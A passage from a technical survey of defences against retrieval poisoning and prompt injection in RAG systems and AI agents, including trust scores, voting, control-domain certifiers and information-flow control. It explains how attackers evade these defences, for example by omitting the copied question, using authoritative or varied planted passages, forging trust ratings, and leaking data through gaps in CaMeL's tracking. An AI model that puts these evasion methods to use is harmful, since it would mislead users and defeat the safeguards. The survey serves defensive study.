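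Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used α = 1 on 120 health documents, ten of which were misleading texts written to resemble the test questions. Across ten questions, the average share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The average share of misleading ones fell only from 32% to 28%, with a drop for four questions, no change for four and a rise for two. The researchers suggest that in those two cases, the new scores pushed down honest documents from low-trust sources and made room for misleading ones.

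With so few questions, the small fall could be chance. The result is still disappointing because the test favoured the defence. All ten misleading documents were labelled AI-generated or user-generated, and both labels have low trust scores. When the researchers gave misleading documents more reputable labels, the system was less able to suppress them.

### Adding trust to other evidence

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, add trust to two other measures instead of multiplying:

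$$\mathrm{trust}(d)=0.45\,\mathrm{prov}(d)+0.35\,c(d)+0.20\,\mathrm{rel}(d)$$

Here prov(*d*) is 1.0 for a source on an approved list, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for a known bad one. Consistency, *c*(*d*), measures how many words the document shares with the other retrieved documents, and rel(*d*) is the document's relevance to the query. The system drops any document that scores below 0.35.

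Adding the scores means a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. The table compares a known bad source with an honest source that isn't on the list.

| | Provenance | Consistency | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bad source | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.045 + 0.21 + 0.18 = 0.435 |
| Honest unlisted source | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.225 + 0.07 + 0.14 = 0.435 |

Both documents stay in, even though the system has already identified one source as bad. Raising the cut-off to 0.44 would remove both. The attacker can influence the two measures that kept the bad document in, by writing text that closely matches the query and by planting several texts that repeat the same words.

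TriShieldRAG also filters documents before applying the trust score, and a panel of three language models votes on the answer afterwards. Mohanty and colleagues tested the whole system with PoisonedRAG's planted texts, using five for each of 100 questions. They then repeated the test after removing the copy of the user's question that normally opens each text and giving the text a more ordinary title. The table shows attack success rates.

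| Planted text | Natural Questions: undefended, defended | HotpotQA: undefended, defended |
|---|---|---|
| With the user's question | 79%, 1% | 89%, 10% |
| Without the user's question | 56%, 62% | 86%, 85% |

The 1% result was due almost entirely to one layer of the defence, the filter, which spotted the copied question. When the attacker left the question out, all 500 planted texts passed the filter, and the trust score and the panel gave no protection.

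Other defences may have the same weakness. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations and confirmed that at least eight used planted texts containing the user's question. When they deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's texts, 93% still reached the search results, and the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%.

TriShieldRAG's trust score failed even though Mohanty and colleagues had labelled the planted texts as poisoned in advance. The labels gave those texts a provenance value of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary documents, so every ordinary document started with a 0.18 advantage in trust score. They acknowledge that this was unrealistic, since a system that could already identify the attacker's documents wouldn't need the defence.

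The consistency measure worked against the defence because texts written to support one false claim share a lot of vocabulary, which raises one another's consistency scores. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, planted texts scored higher on consistency than honest ones once they filled two of the five places. When they filled four, a planted text had the highest overall trust score for 32% of questions on Natural Questions and 63% on HotpotQA.

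When the panel disagreed, the system removed the least trusted third of the documents and tried again. By then the least trusted document could be the unpoisoned one, which helps explain why the defended system did worse than the undefended one on Natural Questions.

### What a model does with a trust note

A system can tell the model how reliable each source is instead of ranking sources by trust. Liang and colleagues tried this on GraphRAG, which, like LightRAG, builds a graph of facts from its documents. In their attack, planted texts add false relations to the graph, each chosen to corrupt the answers to several questions. As a defence, they added a sentence to each text rating its trustworthiness, with 5/5 for clean sources and 3/5 for questionable ones. The attack success rate on the MuSiQue question set fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

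This is a large effect for one added sentence, but the researchers knew which texts were planted and rated them accordingly. A real system would misrate some texts, and an attacker would try to cause those mistakes. Even with correct ratings, the attack succeeded almost half the time. A rating of 1/5 might have worked better than 3/5, which could sound like a moderate recommendation.

The notes may also have helped earlier, when GraphRAG used a language model to build its graph, because that model could read the ratings too. Some of the improvement may have come from keeping false relations out of the graph. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the ratings changed the model's judgement when it answered.

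The model's judgement matters most when the planted text is persuasive. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that uses a single planted document made to look authoritative. The document addresses exactly what the question asks and links everything the question mentions in a chain of evidence. It also attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and gives a recent date. Across six models, AuthChain succeeded 87.0% of the time on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions.

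Another experiment isolated the effect of the authority wording. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without searching and changed the correct answer in genuine documents to a false one. They also made a second version of each false document with added signs of authority. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer when three-quarters of the documents they were given were correct.

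| Model | Plain false documents | With signs of authority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 46.1% |

GPT-4o resisted plain false documents best of the three models, but adding authority to the documents removed this advantage. All three models are old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

The models responded to the form of an argument as well as its truth, so good presentation also helped true documents. In a separate test, three-quarters of the documents were poisoned. When the researchers rewrote the rest as chains of evidence, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 88.2%.

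Neither study combined an accurate low rating with a document written to sound authoritative, so it's unclear which would have more influence. A good test would compare four versions of the same false document, with and without the authoritative wording and with and without the rating. The results so far give reason to doubt that a short note giving the rating would reliably outweigh the wording. Signs of authority outweighed a three-to-one majority of correct documents, and Liang and colleagues' attack still succeeded 45.7% of the time when the ratings were correct.

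An attacker could also easily imitate a note in the text by writing a 5/5 rating into the planted document. The model would then have to work out which rating came from the system. Developers can put the real ratings elsewhere in the context, but the model still reads everything as one stream of text.

If the system ties a trust score to a verified account or signing key, an attacker shouldn't be able to raise the score by imitating a trusted source. A false report that names a safety institute still comes from the attacker's account. The score is vulnerable if the system infers the source from the text or accepts a label that the document's author supplied.

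### Stolen and earned reputations

A trust score based only on the source fails if an attacker takes over that source, even if the system identifies it correctly. Signatures fail against insiders for the same reason. If an attacker breaks into the safety body's website and posts a false notice about Alder's certificate, the notice gets the safety body's trust score.

A small edit also leaves the similarity score almost unchanged. When *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, the old and new passages had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. If the trust score stays the same, the product of the two scores barely changes.

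TriShieldRAG's rule protects a compromised source even more. An approved source gets 0.45 from provenance alone, which is above the cut-off of 0.35, so the trust score can never remove its documents, however false they are.

Kumar and Sahaym limit how much trust can excuse. Their system estimates the probability *p* that a document is malicious, and blocks the document if:

$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\rho\,\kappa}$$

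The developer sets ρ, the cost of letting a malicious document through divided by the cost of blocking an honest one. The source's record sets κ, which starts at 1 and ranges from 0.25 for the most trusted sources to 20 for the least. With ρ = 10, the system blocks a document from a new source if *p*, the probability that the document is malicious, is at least 9%. For the most trusted sources, the threshold is 29%. The lower limit on κ means that the system can still block documents from trusted sources, but this helps only if it can estimate *p* from the text, which is hard when the document contains a plausible false number.

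Their experiments don't show that this use of trust works. Every planted document came from a source that the researchers had invented for it, so the source's name alone was enough to tell every poisoned document from the clean ones. The researchers therefore don't claim that trust helped to detect poisoned documents.

A patient attacker can also earn a good reputation. Suppose the attacker's site publishes 18 accurate pages about valve sizes and materials, which raises its score under the simple formula to 0.95. It then publishes a false report about Alder. The workflow may have placed the order before anyone proves the report false, and that proof lowers the site's score only to 19/21, or about 0.90. It would take 18 proven falsehoods in total to bring the score back to 0.5.

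Scoring a source separately on each subject would help if it had earned its trust with accurate pages about something unrelated. A system could also count a false safety report more heavily than a wrong valve size. Neither change stops an attacker who waits for one valuable decision, or who abandons a discredited name and starts again under a new one with the initial score of 0.5. Kumar and Sahaym leave the problem of new names to whatever system verifies the sources' identities.

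Attackers can also try to lower an honest source's score, which Kumar and Sahaym list as a possible goal. If scores depend on user feedback, for example, an attacker could repeatedly report Alder's accurate delivery records as wrong. The workflow might then prefer Cedar's evidence even if it reads no planted documents.

### The cost to new and minority sources

Lowering the starting score would make new identities less useful to attackers, but it would also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Sources that disagree with the majority also score lower if the score rewards consistency. Suppose a small trade magazine is the first to report that Cedar's certificate has been withdrawn. It isn't on TriShieldRAG's list, so its provenance value is 0.5. If its report has a relevance of 0.6 and shares no vocabulary with the other results, it scores 0.225 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.345, and the system drops it,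 even though it kept the known bad source in the earlier example, which scored 0.435.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured this cost in Aegis, an open-source memory system for AI agents that Karunanidhi's company develops. Aegis ranks stored memories by adding similarity, trust and some smaller terms. Memories that come from web pages or tool results have a trust value of 0, and those from the user's own conversations have 0.7. If the other terms are equal, a trusted memory stays ahead as long as the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is below:

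$$\Delta_{\mathrm{sim}}<\frac{w_t\times0.7}{w_s}$$

Here *w*ₜ is the weight on trust and *w*ₛ the weight on similarity. The defaults, *w*ₜ = 0.15 and *w*ₛ = 0.60, give a margin of 0.175. Karunanidhi planted 360 false memories, three for each of 120 questions, and worded them like the questions. Their similarity scores were therefore 0.32 higher than those of the genuine evidence, and the default trust weight was too small to stop them. Raising *w*ₜ to 0.35 and lowering *w*ₛ to 0.45 increased the margin to 0.544.

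| Test | Accuracy without trust weighting | Default weights | Heavier trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories planted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories, with many harmless untrusted ones | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No attack, but the true evidence is untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

Accuracy was 85.0% before the attack. The heavier weight recovered part of the loss in the first test. Its 70.0% accuracy in the second test is partly a side effect of removing harmless untrusted memories, which contained no answers and were distractions.

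In the last test, nobody attacked the system, but the correct answers came from untrusted sources. With the heavier weight, the search returned no memory containing the needed evidence for any of the 120 questions, and the system mostly replied that it didn't know. An attacker who could get an honest source classified as untrusted could therefore keep the system from retrieving any of that source's evidence.

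Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would both stop the attack and keep honest evidence from untrusted sources. The conclusion is based on the formula and the two tested settings, so a value between them might be a tolerable compromise for some collections. But the attacker can keep improving the wording of the planted text, which raises the weight needed to stop the attack.

As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the context untrusted material can occupy. The purchasing workflow might reserve one of its five places for a source with a low score. The trade magazine's report could then reach the model, but the attacker's articles couldn't fill the other four places. Karunanidhi hasn't tested this, and the attacker could still compete for the reserved place, which matters because AuthChain needed only one document.

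## Agreement between independent sources

A trust score rates each source separately. A system can also check whether other sources support the same claim, which lets it use honest sources that have no reputation yet. This agreement is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. TriShieldRAG's consistency measure, which was meant to check for agreement, failed because the attacker's texts agreed with one another.

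Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what agreement is worth in a simple case. Three reports give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the shared answer is true are:

$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}=\left(\frac{0.65}{0.35}\right)^{w}$$

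Here *w* is the number of independent reports that the three are worth. It depends on how strongly their errors are correlated:

| Correlation between errors | Worth of three reports (*w*) | Chance that the answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Correlation between sources usually isn't visible in their text. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no method that sees only the reports can always tell copying from independent confirmation. Two honest observers may write nearly the same thing, and one source can appear in many wordings. In one of Bara's tests, AI agents wrote up to 32 reports from a single source, and a program combined them as if they were independent. The program's estimated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with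 32.

### RobustRAG: an answer from each passage

In ordinary RAG the model reads all the passages together, so one planted passage can change how it treats the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed RobustRAG to prevent this. Its main version has five steps:

1. The retriever returns *k* passages, usually ten in the tests.
2. The model answers the question once from each passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
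3. A program extracts keywords and counts how many of the answers contain each one. Repeating a keyword within an answer adds nothing.
4. The program discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
5. The model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

The guarantee is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where RobustRAG simply takes a vote. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the votes that honest passages give to the two leading answers, and *k′* the number of poisoned passages. Each poisoned passage adds at most one vote, so the attacker can't change the winner if:

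$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

Suppose nine honest passages give Alder five votes and Birch three, with one "don't know". A single planted passage can raise Birch only to four, so Alder still wins. For free-form answers, the researchers work out every set of keywords the attacker could leave in place and check the model's answer to each.

With RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions when one of ten passages was poisoned. These figures are for two old models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the defence. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual attacks on the short-answer questions from 37–97% to 3–15%. It took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

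The limit applies to poisoned passages that reach the model, however few there are in the corpus. As more of the retrieved passages are poisoned, RobustRAG can guarantee fewer answers, and at five out of ten it can guarantee none. Calculating the guarantee also requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so researchers can do it only on test questions, and a purchasing manager can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

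### Questions that need several documents

This method doesn't suit the valve purchase. One document gives Alder's price, another its delivery time and a third the company's rules. A model that reads only one of them can't determine which supplier to choose, so most of the separate answers would be "I don't know".

Letting the model read passages in small groups helps somewhat. In one test, groups of three removed a seven-point loss in accuracy. But ten passages make only four groups, so one poisoned passage affects a quarter of the votes instead of a tenth.

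Xiang and colleagues focused on questions that a single passage can answer. For questions that need more than one, they suggest splitting the question into simpler ones and using RobustRAG on each. The workflow could establish each supplier's price, certificate and delivery time this way, then apply the purchasing rule. RobustRAG's guarantee wouldn't cover the choice of questions, which planted text can influence. Voting also wouldn't help with the rule itself, which needs a provenance check instead.

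### Three passages with one owner

Suppose the workflow asks which supplier's valves fail least often, and retrieves these five passages:

| Passage | Supplier it favours | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison article | Cedar | The attacker |
| Engineering blog | Cedar | The attacker |
| Buyers' newsletter | Cedar | The attacker |
| Magazine's valve test | Alder | A trade magazine |
| Survey of factories | Alder | An engineering institute |

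If each passage has one vote, Cedar wins by three to two. RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't apply, because most of the passages are poisoned. Alder wins by two to one if each control domain has one vote, because the attacker's three sites then share a single vote. But the system has to know that the three sites have the same owner, and their names and designs may make them look unrelated.

### Counting control domains

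Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, use control domains to protect actions such as payments. Their certifier is a program that either lets an action go ahead or refers it to a person. For every statement of a fact, it needs a dependency set, which lists the parties that could each corrupt the statement on their own. Three statements that Alder's certificate is valid might have these sets:

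| Statement | Dependency set |
|---|---|
| Safety body's register | Safety body |
| Trade directory, which copies the register | Directory, safety body |
| Laboratory's own inspection | Laboratory |

A hitting set is a group of parties that includes at least one member of every dependency set. The size of the smallest such group, the minimum hitting set, is the number of parties an attacker must corrupt to affect every statement. If *D*ᵢ is the dependency set of statement *i*, and *X* is a group of parties, this number is:

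$$m=\min\{|X|:X\cap D_i\neq\emptyset\ \text{for every } i\}$$

The safety body and the laboratory together cover all three sets, but neither covers them alone, so *m* = 2. An attacker who corrupted only the safety body could change two of the three statements and win a simple vote. The laboratory's statement would still differ from the other two, so a certifier that required unanimity would refer the case to a person.

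When the sources are fully separate, the certifier can do more than detect a disagreement. Suppose there are *N* sources and the attacker controls at most *k* of them. The certifier accepts a value if at least *N* − *k* sources support it and no other value has that much support. The honest sources alone give the true value *N* − *k* votes, while a false value gets at most *k*. The true value is therefore the only one to qualify whenever:

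$$N>2k$$

The certifier needs three sources to tolerate one corrupt source, and five to tolerate two. In the example with three owners, Alder has the two votes required and Cedar has one. With two sources, the certifier can detect a conflict but can't determine which source is right.

### What the certifier checks in a payment

A payment has several fields, and agreement protects only some of them:

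| Field | How the certifier decides |
|---|---|
| Payee | Vote among separate sources |
| Amount | Comparison with the amount the company authorised |
| Account number | The bank's check of the account name, and the company's list of approved accounts |

The comparison limits the amount but doesn't prove that the invoice is correct. The account number often comes from a single source, so its safety depends on records that Pandey and colleagues assume the attacker can't alter. The certifier also doesn't check the purpose of the payment. If the forged 14-day rule had already led the company to order from Cedar, the order and the invoice would both correctly name Cedar, and the certifier could approve the payment.

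The researchers tested the certifier on payments with five sources and compared it with an ordinary agent that read all five together. For each model, they ran 54 cases in which one source contained a planted instruction and 26 cases without an attack.

| Model | Followed the instruction when reading that source alone | Ordinary agent: wrong payments under attack | Certifier: wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
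| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With 54 attacks per model, the certifier's true failure rate could still be about 5%. The attacker also stayed within the limit of one source in five, where the mathematics already predicts that the certifier will succeed if the model reads the honest sources correctly. The same model reads every source, so it could misread several in the same way. But in a separate test with 654 readings of honest sources per set-up, no two sources in the same case produced the same wrong value. Pandey and colleagues haven't tested the certifier on live models against an attacker who keeps adapting.

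The certifier needs one model call per source, so it made five calls here instead of one. It needlessly referred at most 4% of unattacked payments to a person. With three sources and a rule requiring unanimity, that rose to as much as 12%, and a single corrupted source could stop a payment.

Separate sources are also scarce. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people and organisations on government sanctions lists. About 75% appeared to depend on a single issuing authority, and only 15% had three or more. These figures probably overstate how independent the sources are, since authorities may share information.

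Sources that seem independent can rely on the same service. Of 450 packages examined in npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, 16% seemed to have three independent sources of evidence for where their code came from: the registry, a signed build record and the code repository. But the build record and the repository both depended on GitHub, so no package had three independent sources.

### Who decides which sources are separate

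Someone has to write the dependency sets. For sanctions and software, Pandey and colleagues compiled them from published records of who issued what, and they suggest reviewing the sets every three months. They put all sources of unknown origin in one shared domain, so an attacker who hides the ownership of three websites gets one vote instead of three.

The company loses good evidence under this rule, because two honest but unidentified reviewers also share a vote. The rule fails if the attacker registers three companies that the reviewer accepts as unrelated. It also gives attackers a reason to target the reviewer's list, either by persuading whoever maintains it or by breaking into it.

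Sources with separate owners can still rely on the same information, as when two magazines repeat one press release. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model, corpus or tool may likewise provide much less independent information than three messages suggest. If three subagents all read the comparison article, their agreement about Cedar adds little evidence beyond the article itself.

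A developer might instruct the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this with problems whose exact answers they could calculate. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems where reports from the same source had independent errors. Their estimates got worse because they ignored useful evidence. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when errors were independent, but improved them when the reports were copies. An attacker can publish the same false claim on every site they own, so counting each owner once is sensible for security even though it discards some useful evidence from honest sources.

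### Manufacturing agreement

Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured how often an attacker's passages outnumber legitimate ones among the top five retrieved. They planted three passages per question, each supporting the same false answer in different words. All three reached the top five for 52.9% of questions, which gave the attacker a majority.

One test compared RobustRAG with the method from *ReliabilityRAG*, which looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another and favours the more reliable ones. When at least one planted passage reached the model, the attack succeeded 51.2% of the time against either defence and 57.6% with no defence. Each defence also reduced clean accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%. The two defences gave identical answers in this short-answer test, so it provides little evidence about the value of ReliabilityRAG's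 preference for reliable documents.

The attack's success rate against the two defences rose with the number of planted passages retrieved, from 22.8% with one to 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. This is consistent with RobustRAG's guarantee, which requires enough useful honest passages to outvote the planted ones. The test added the planted passages directly to the list of candidates. When they had to compete in the full corpus, they formed a majority for only 19.9% of questions.

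Li and colleagues' own defence, CoordGuard, treats close agreement as a warning sign. It removes the group of passages that most resemble both one another and the question. This cut the attack's success rate to 16.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 19.2%, mainly because the removed passages sometimes included the only genuine evidence. A milder setting kept clean accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed.

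In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) found that varying the wording of planted passages made them more likely to mislead a model and harder to filter out. They gave a model six planted passages, two passages that supported the correct answer, and two others. The model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were near-identical copies and 22.8% of the time when they were worded differently. A filter based on shared words caught every set of copies and none of the varied sets.

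An attacker can also fake agreement within one document, whereas FORGE spread it over several. A document in the *ToxicRAG* attack first states the accepted answer, then describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and finally names up to 15 authorities as endorsing the new answer. The attack succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases across four small models and three question sets. The corpora were also small, with 115 to 9,139 honest passages. Changing the number of authorities from 5 to 25 made little difference, so the invented history may matter more than the length of the list.

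The *ToxicRAG* experiments didn't include RobustRAG. In principle, RobustRAG would give the document one vote, however many authorities it names. Counting control domains would do the same, because all the endorsements come from the document's writer.

### TRIS: checking the content instead

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, examine what the passages contain rather than who owns them. Their defence has three parts. A clustering step converts the passages into vectors with a different embedding model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest. A filter removes passages that open by repeating the question. A memory check uses a language model to answer the question without any documents, then removes passages that clearly contradict that answer.

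Clustering and the filter alone reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA. An adaptive attacker can avoid the filter by rewording the question, and almost all the reworded passages still ranked in the top 50. This attack succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions. Adding the memory check reduced that to 15% and raised the share of correct answers under attack from 43% to 61%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per query, compared with about 0.35 seconds for the rest of the defence.

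TRIS offers no guarantee, and the researchers haven't tested an attacker who knows which embedding model the clustering uses. TRIS also needs a long list of passages. With only five, the same number as in the valve workflow, the clusters were unreliable, so PoisonedRAG succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

Bin Munir and colleagues found that neither TRIS nor a well-tuned RobustRAG was clearly better. RobustRAG held PoisonedRAG's success rate to 6.7% on Natural Questions and 3.3% on HotpotQA, in a test with 30 questions from each. It is unclear from their results how much accuracy is lost by isolating documents from each other. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several documents, their simplified version of RobustRAG answered 5% correctly in one test and 53% in a smaller one with the same setting, and they couldn't explain the difference.

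The memory check can't test facts that the model never learned. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it returned no judgement and kept every passage. A company's private purchasing rules wouldn't be in the training data either, so the check would probably keep the forged amendment.

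## Limiting what retrieved text may change

Checks on a document's source, content and agreement with other documents can all miss planted text, so some defences assume that it will reach the model and limit what it can change. The simplest defence stops retrieved text from changing the workflow's plan. Stricter ones restrict what the workflow may do after it has read text from outsiders.

### Restating the original request

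In the FORGE attack, planted documents lead a research agent to add subtasks about the attacker's subject. Pan and colleagues designed Root Query Anchoring to keep the subtasks close to the user's request. The agent stores the request at the start and gives it to the planner again when it generates subtasks from retrieved documents and when it extracts findings and proposes questions for the next round.

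In simplified notation, if *q* is the original request, *t*ᵢ the current subtask and $\mathcal{D}_i$ the documents found for it, the planner *L* now produces the next subtasks from all three:

$$\mathcal{T}_{i+1}=L(q,t_i,\mathcal{D}_i)$$

Without the defence, *q* is missing from this step. The method needs no training and doesn't try to recognise planted documents.

Pan and colleagues compared the defence with three others on ten questions, using five planted documents per question. PRISM is the weighted share of a report's claims that match the planted documents. RACE measures each report's quality against a reference.

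| Defence | PRISM | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.50 |
| Rewording the query | 24.6% | 0.49 |
| Removing text with unusual wording | 29.3% | 0.50 |
| Retrieving more documents, to dilute the planted ones | 23.9% | 0.51 |
| Root Query Anchoring | 18.3% | 0.62 |

Root Query Anchoring was the only defence that clearly improved the reports, probably because it kept them on topic. These reports were all written under attack, so the gain might be smaller when no attacker is pulling the agent off topic. Its lead of 5.6 percentage points over the next-best defence is also uncertain because the test used only ten questions. Root Query Anchoring reduced PRISM on two other agents, from 15.9% to 6.6% on DeerFlow and from 7.5% to 4.0% on Perplexica, though scores varied widely between questions.

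The defence leaves the planted documents in the search results. In the nuclear fusion example, it cut the share of subtasks that followed the attacker's narrative from 77% to 32%, but 27% of the report's weighted claims still matched the planted documents. Pan and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could keep planted documents among the evidence by wording them to match the original request.

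In the valve attack, the manager asked for a choice under the company's rules. A search for special delivery rules is close to that request, so Root Query Anchoring would probably keep the search, which turns up the forged amendment.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is an older computer security method that tracks where data came from and restricts its use accordingly. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in three steps.

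First, the system attaches an integrity label to every piece of data, either T for trusted or U for untrusted. Next, whenever the system makes something new from several inputs, it combines their labels. The symbol ⊔ stands for combining, and one untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted:

$$T\sqcup T=T,\qquad T\sqcup U=U,\qquad U\sqcup U=U$$

A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, because any of that text could have influenced it. Finally, ordinary software checks the labels before each consequential action, such as a payment. If ℓ₀ is the label of the decision to act, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of details such as the payee and the amount, the strictest version of the check allows the action only if:

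$$\ell_0\sqcup\ell_1\sqcup\cdots\sqcup\ell_n=T$$

The check doesn't ask a model whether the text looks malicious, so better wording won't get an attacker past it.

Here is what happens when the purchasing workflow reads its five documents in order:

| The workflow reads | Label of that document | Label of the context | Payment allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing policy | T | T | Yes |
| Alder's delivery record | T | T | Yes |
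| Birch's quotation | U | U | No |
| Cedar's product page | U | U | No |
| Comparison article | U | U | No |

The hidden instruction in the comparison article can no longer cause a payment, but the workflow had already lost permission to make payments when it read a legitimate quotation two documents earlier.

The result also depends on correct labels. If the system trusts everything in the company's files, it labels the forged 14-day amendment T, and the amendment passes every later check. Labelling documents by their verified author would give it a U instead.

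A second kind of label records who may read the data. If purchasing and finance staff may read one file, and purchasing and legal staff another, only purchasing staff may read a summary of both. Before the workflow sends an email, the system can check that every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. This check would stop an attacker from getting the rivals' quotations by email.

### CaMeL and FIDES

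A workflow that loses its permissions as soon as it reads an outside document isn't much use. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) and FIDES (Costa et al.) both avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the planner. They draw on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools but sees only a placeholder for the untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads the text but can't call tools.

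Suppose the planner needs Birch's price. It calls the quarantined model to extract the price from a placeholder holding the quotation, and the answer goes into a second placeholder. The planner can pass the second placeholder to another tool without receiving the quotation. An instruction in the quotation might make the quarantined model return the wrong price, but it can't make the planner send an email.

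CaMeL and FIDES differ when the next step depends on what the retrieved text contains. In CaMeL, the planner writes a program from the user's request before the system reads any untrusted text, so retrieved text can't add a step. In FIDES, the planner works one step at a time and can inspect the text behind a placeholder. If it does, its context becomes untrusted, and the system refuses consequential actions from then on.

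| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| When the system sets the plan | Before it reads untrusted data | Step by step |
| Can the planner read untrusted text? | No | Yes, but it loses permissions |
| Suitable valve task | Extract three prices and pick the lowest | Read an unfamiliar report and decide what to look up next |
| Main cost | It can't change course because of what it finds | It may be unable to act on what it finds |

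Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its label checks switched off. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks. However, they had labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack used, which a real company couldn't do in advance. They also excluded attacks that changed only the text of an answer, which would include biasing a supplier recommendation.

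The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text recovered part of the loss, except in travel, where the checks rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o struggled with the placeholders. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Better models should continue to reduce such mistakes, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids. In many of the banking failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the checks are meant to stop.

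*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a similar drawback for CaMeL, which completes half as many banking tasks when its policy checks are switched on.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) compared CaMeL with the paper's own system, ELBA, on the Slack tasks. An ELBA agent writes short programs one at a time and may read data before writing the next. When it reads untrusted data, its permissions drop to those of the data's source. With policies enforced, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, which probably explains part of the difference, but the two systems also enforced different policies.

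All four models in that comparison, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's Slack attacks without any policy. To find out what the policies added, Zhou and colleagues forced ELBA's subagents to obey the planted instructions, as if an attacker had found wording that always worked. ELBA then resisted 58% to 84% of the attacks without policies, depending on the model, and all of them with policies. However, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67–76% without policies to 40–48% with them.

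### Gaps in the tracking

The guarantee holds only where the system tracks every flow of data. Garby and colleagues found two places where CaMeL doesn't, one of which involves a branch that a program skips. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "yes", then changes it to "no" only if a customer's secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret. The flag still reveals that the balance is high, and the program can use it to decide whether to email someone.

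The other gap is in the ordinary retry loop that runs CaMeL's programs, which is outside the tracked program. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker could learn the secret one bit at a time by repeating the attempt with different conditions. Both gaps concern leaks rather than false facts, and exploiting either would take a carefully constructed program.

Garby and colleagues built an agent and gave a machine-checked proof that its tracking is correct. On the banking tasks, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. FIDES also has a proof, but only for one fixed agent design. FIDES also deliberately leaves some indirect flows untracked, such as what an observer could learn from the order of an agent's tool calls.

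### Planning to need fewer approvals

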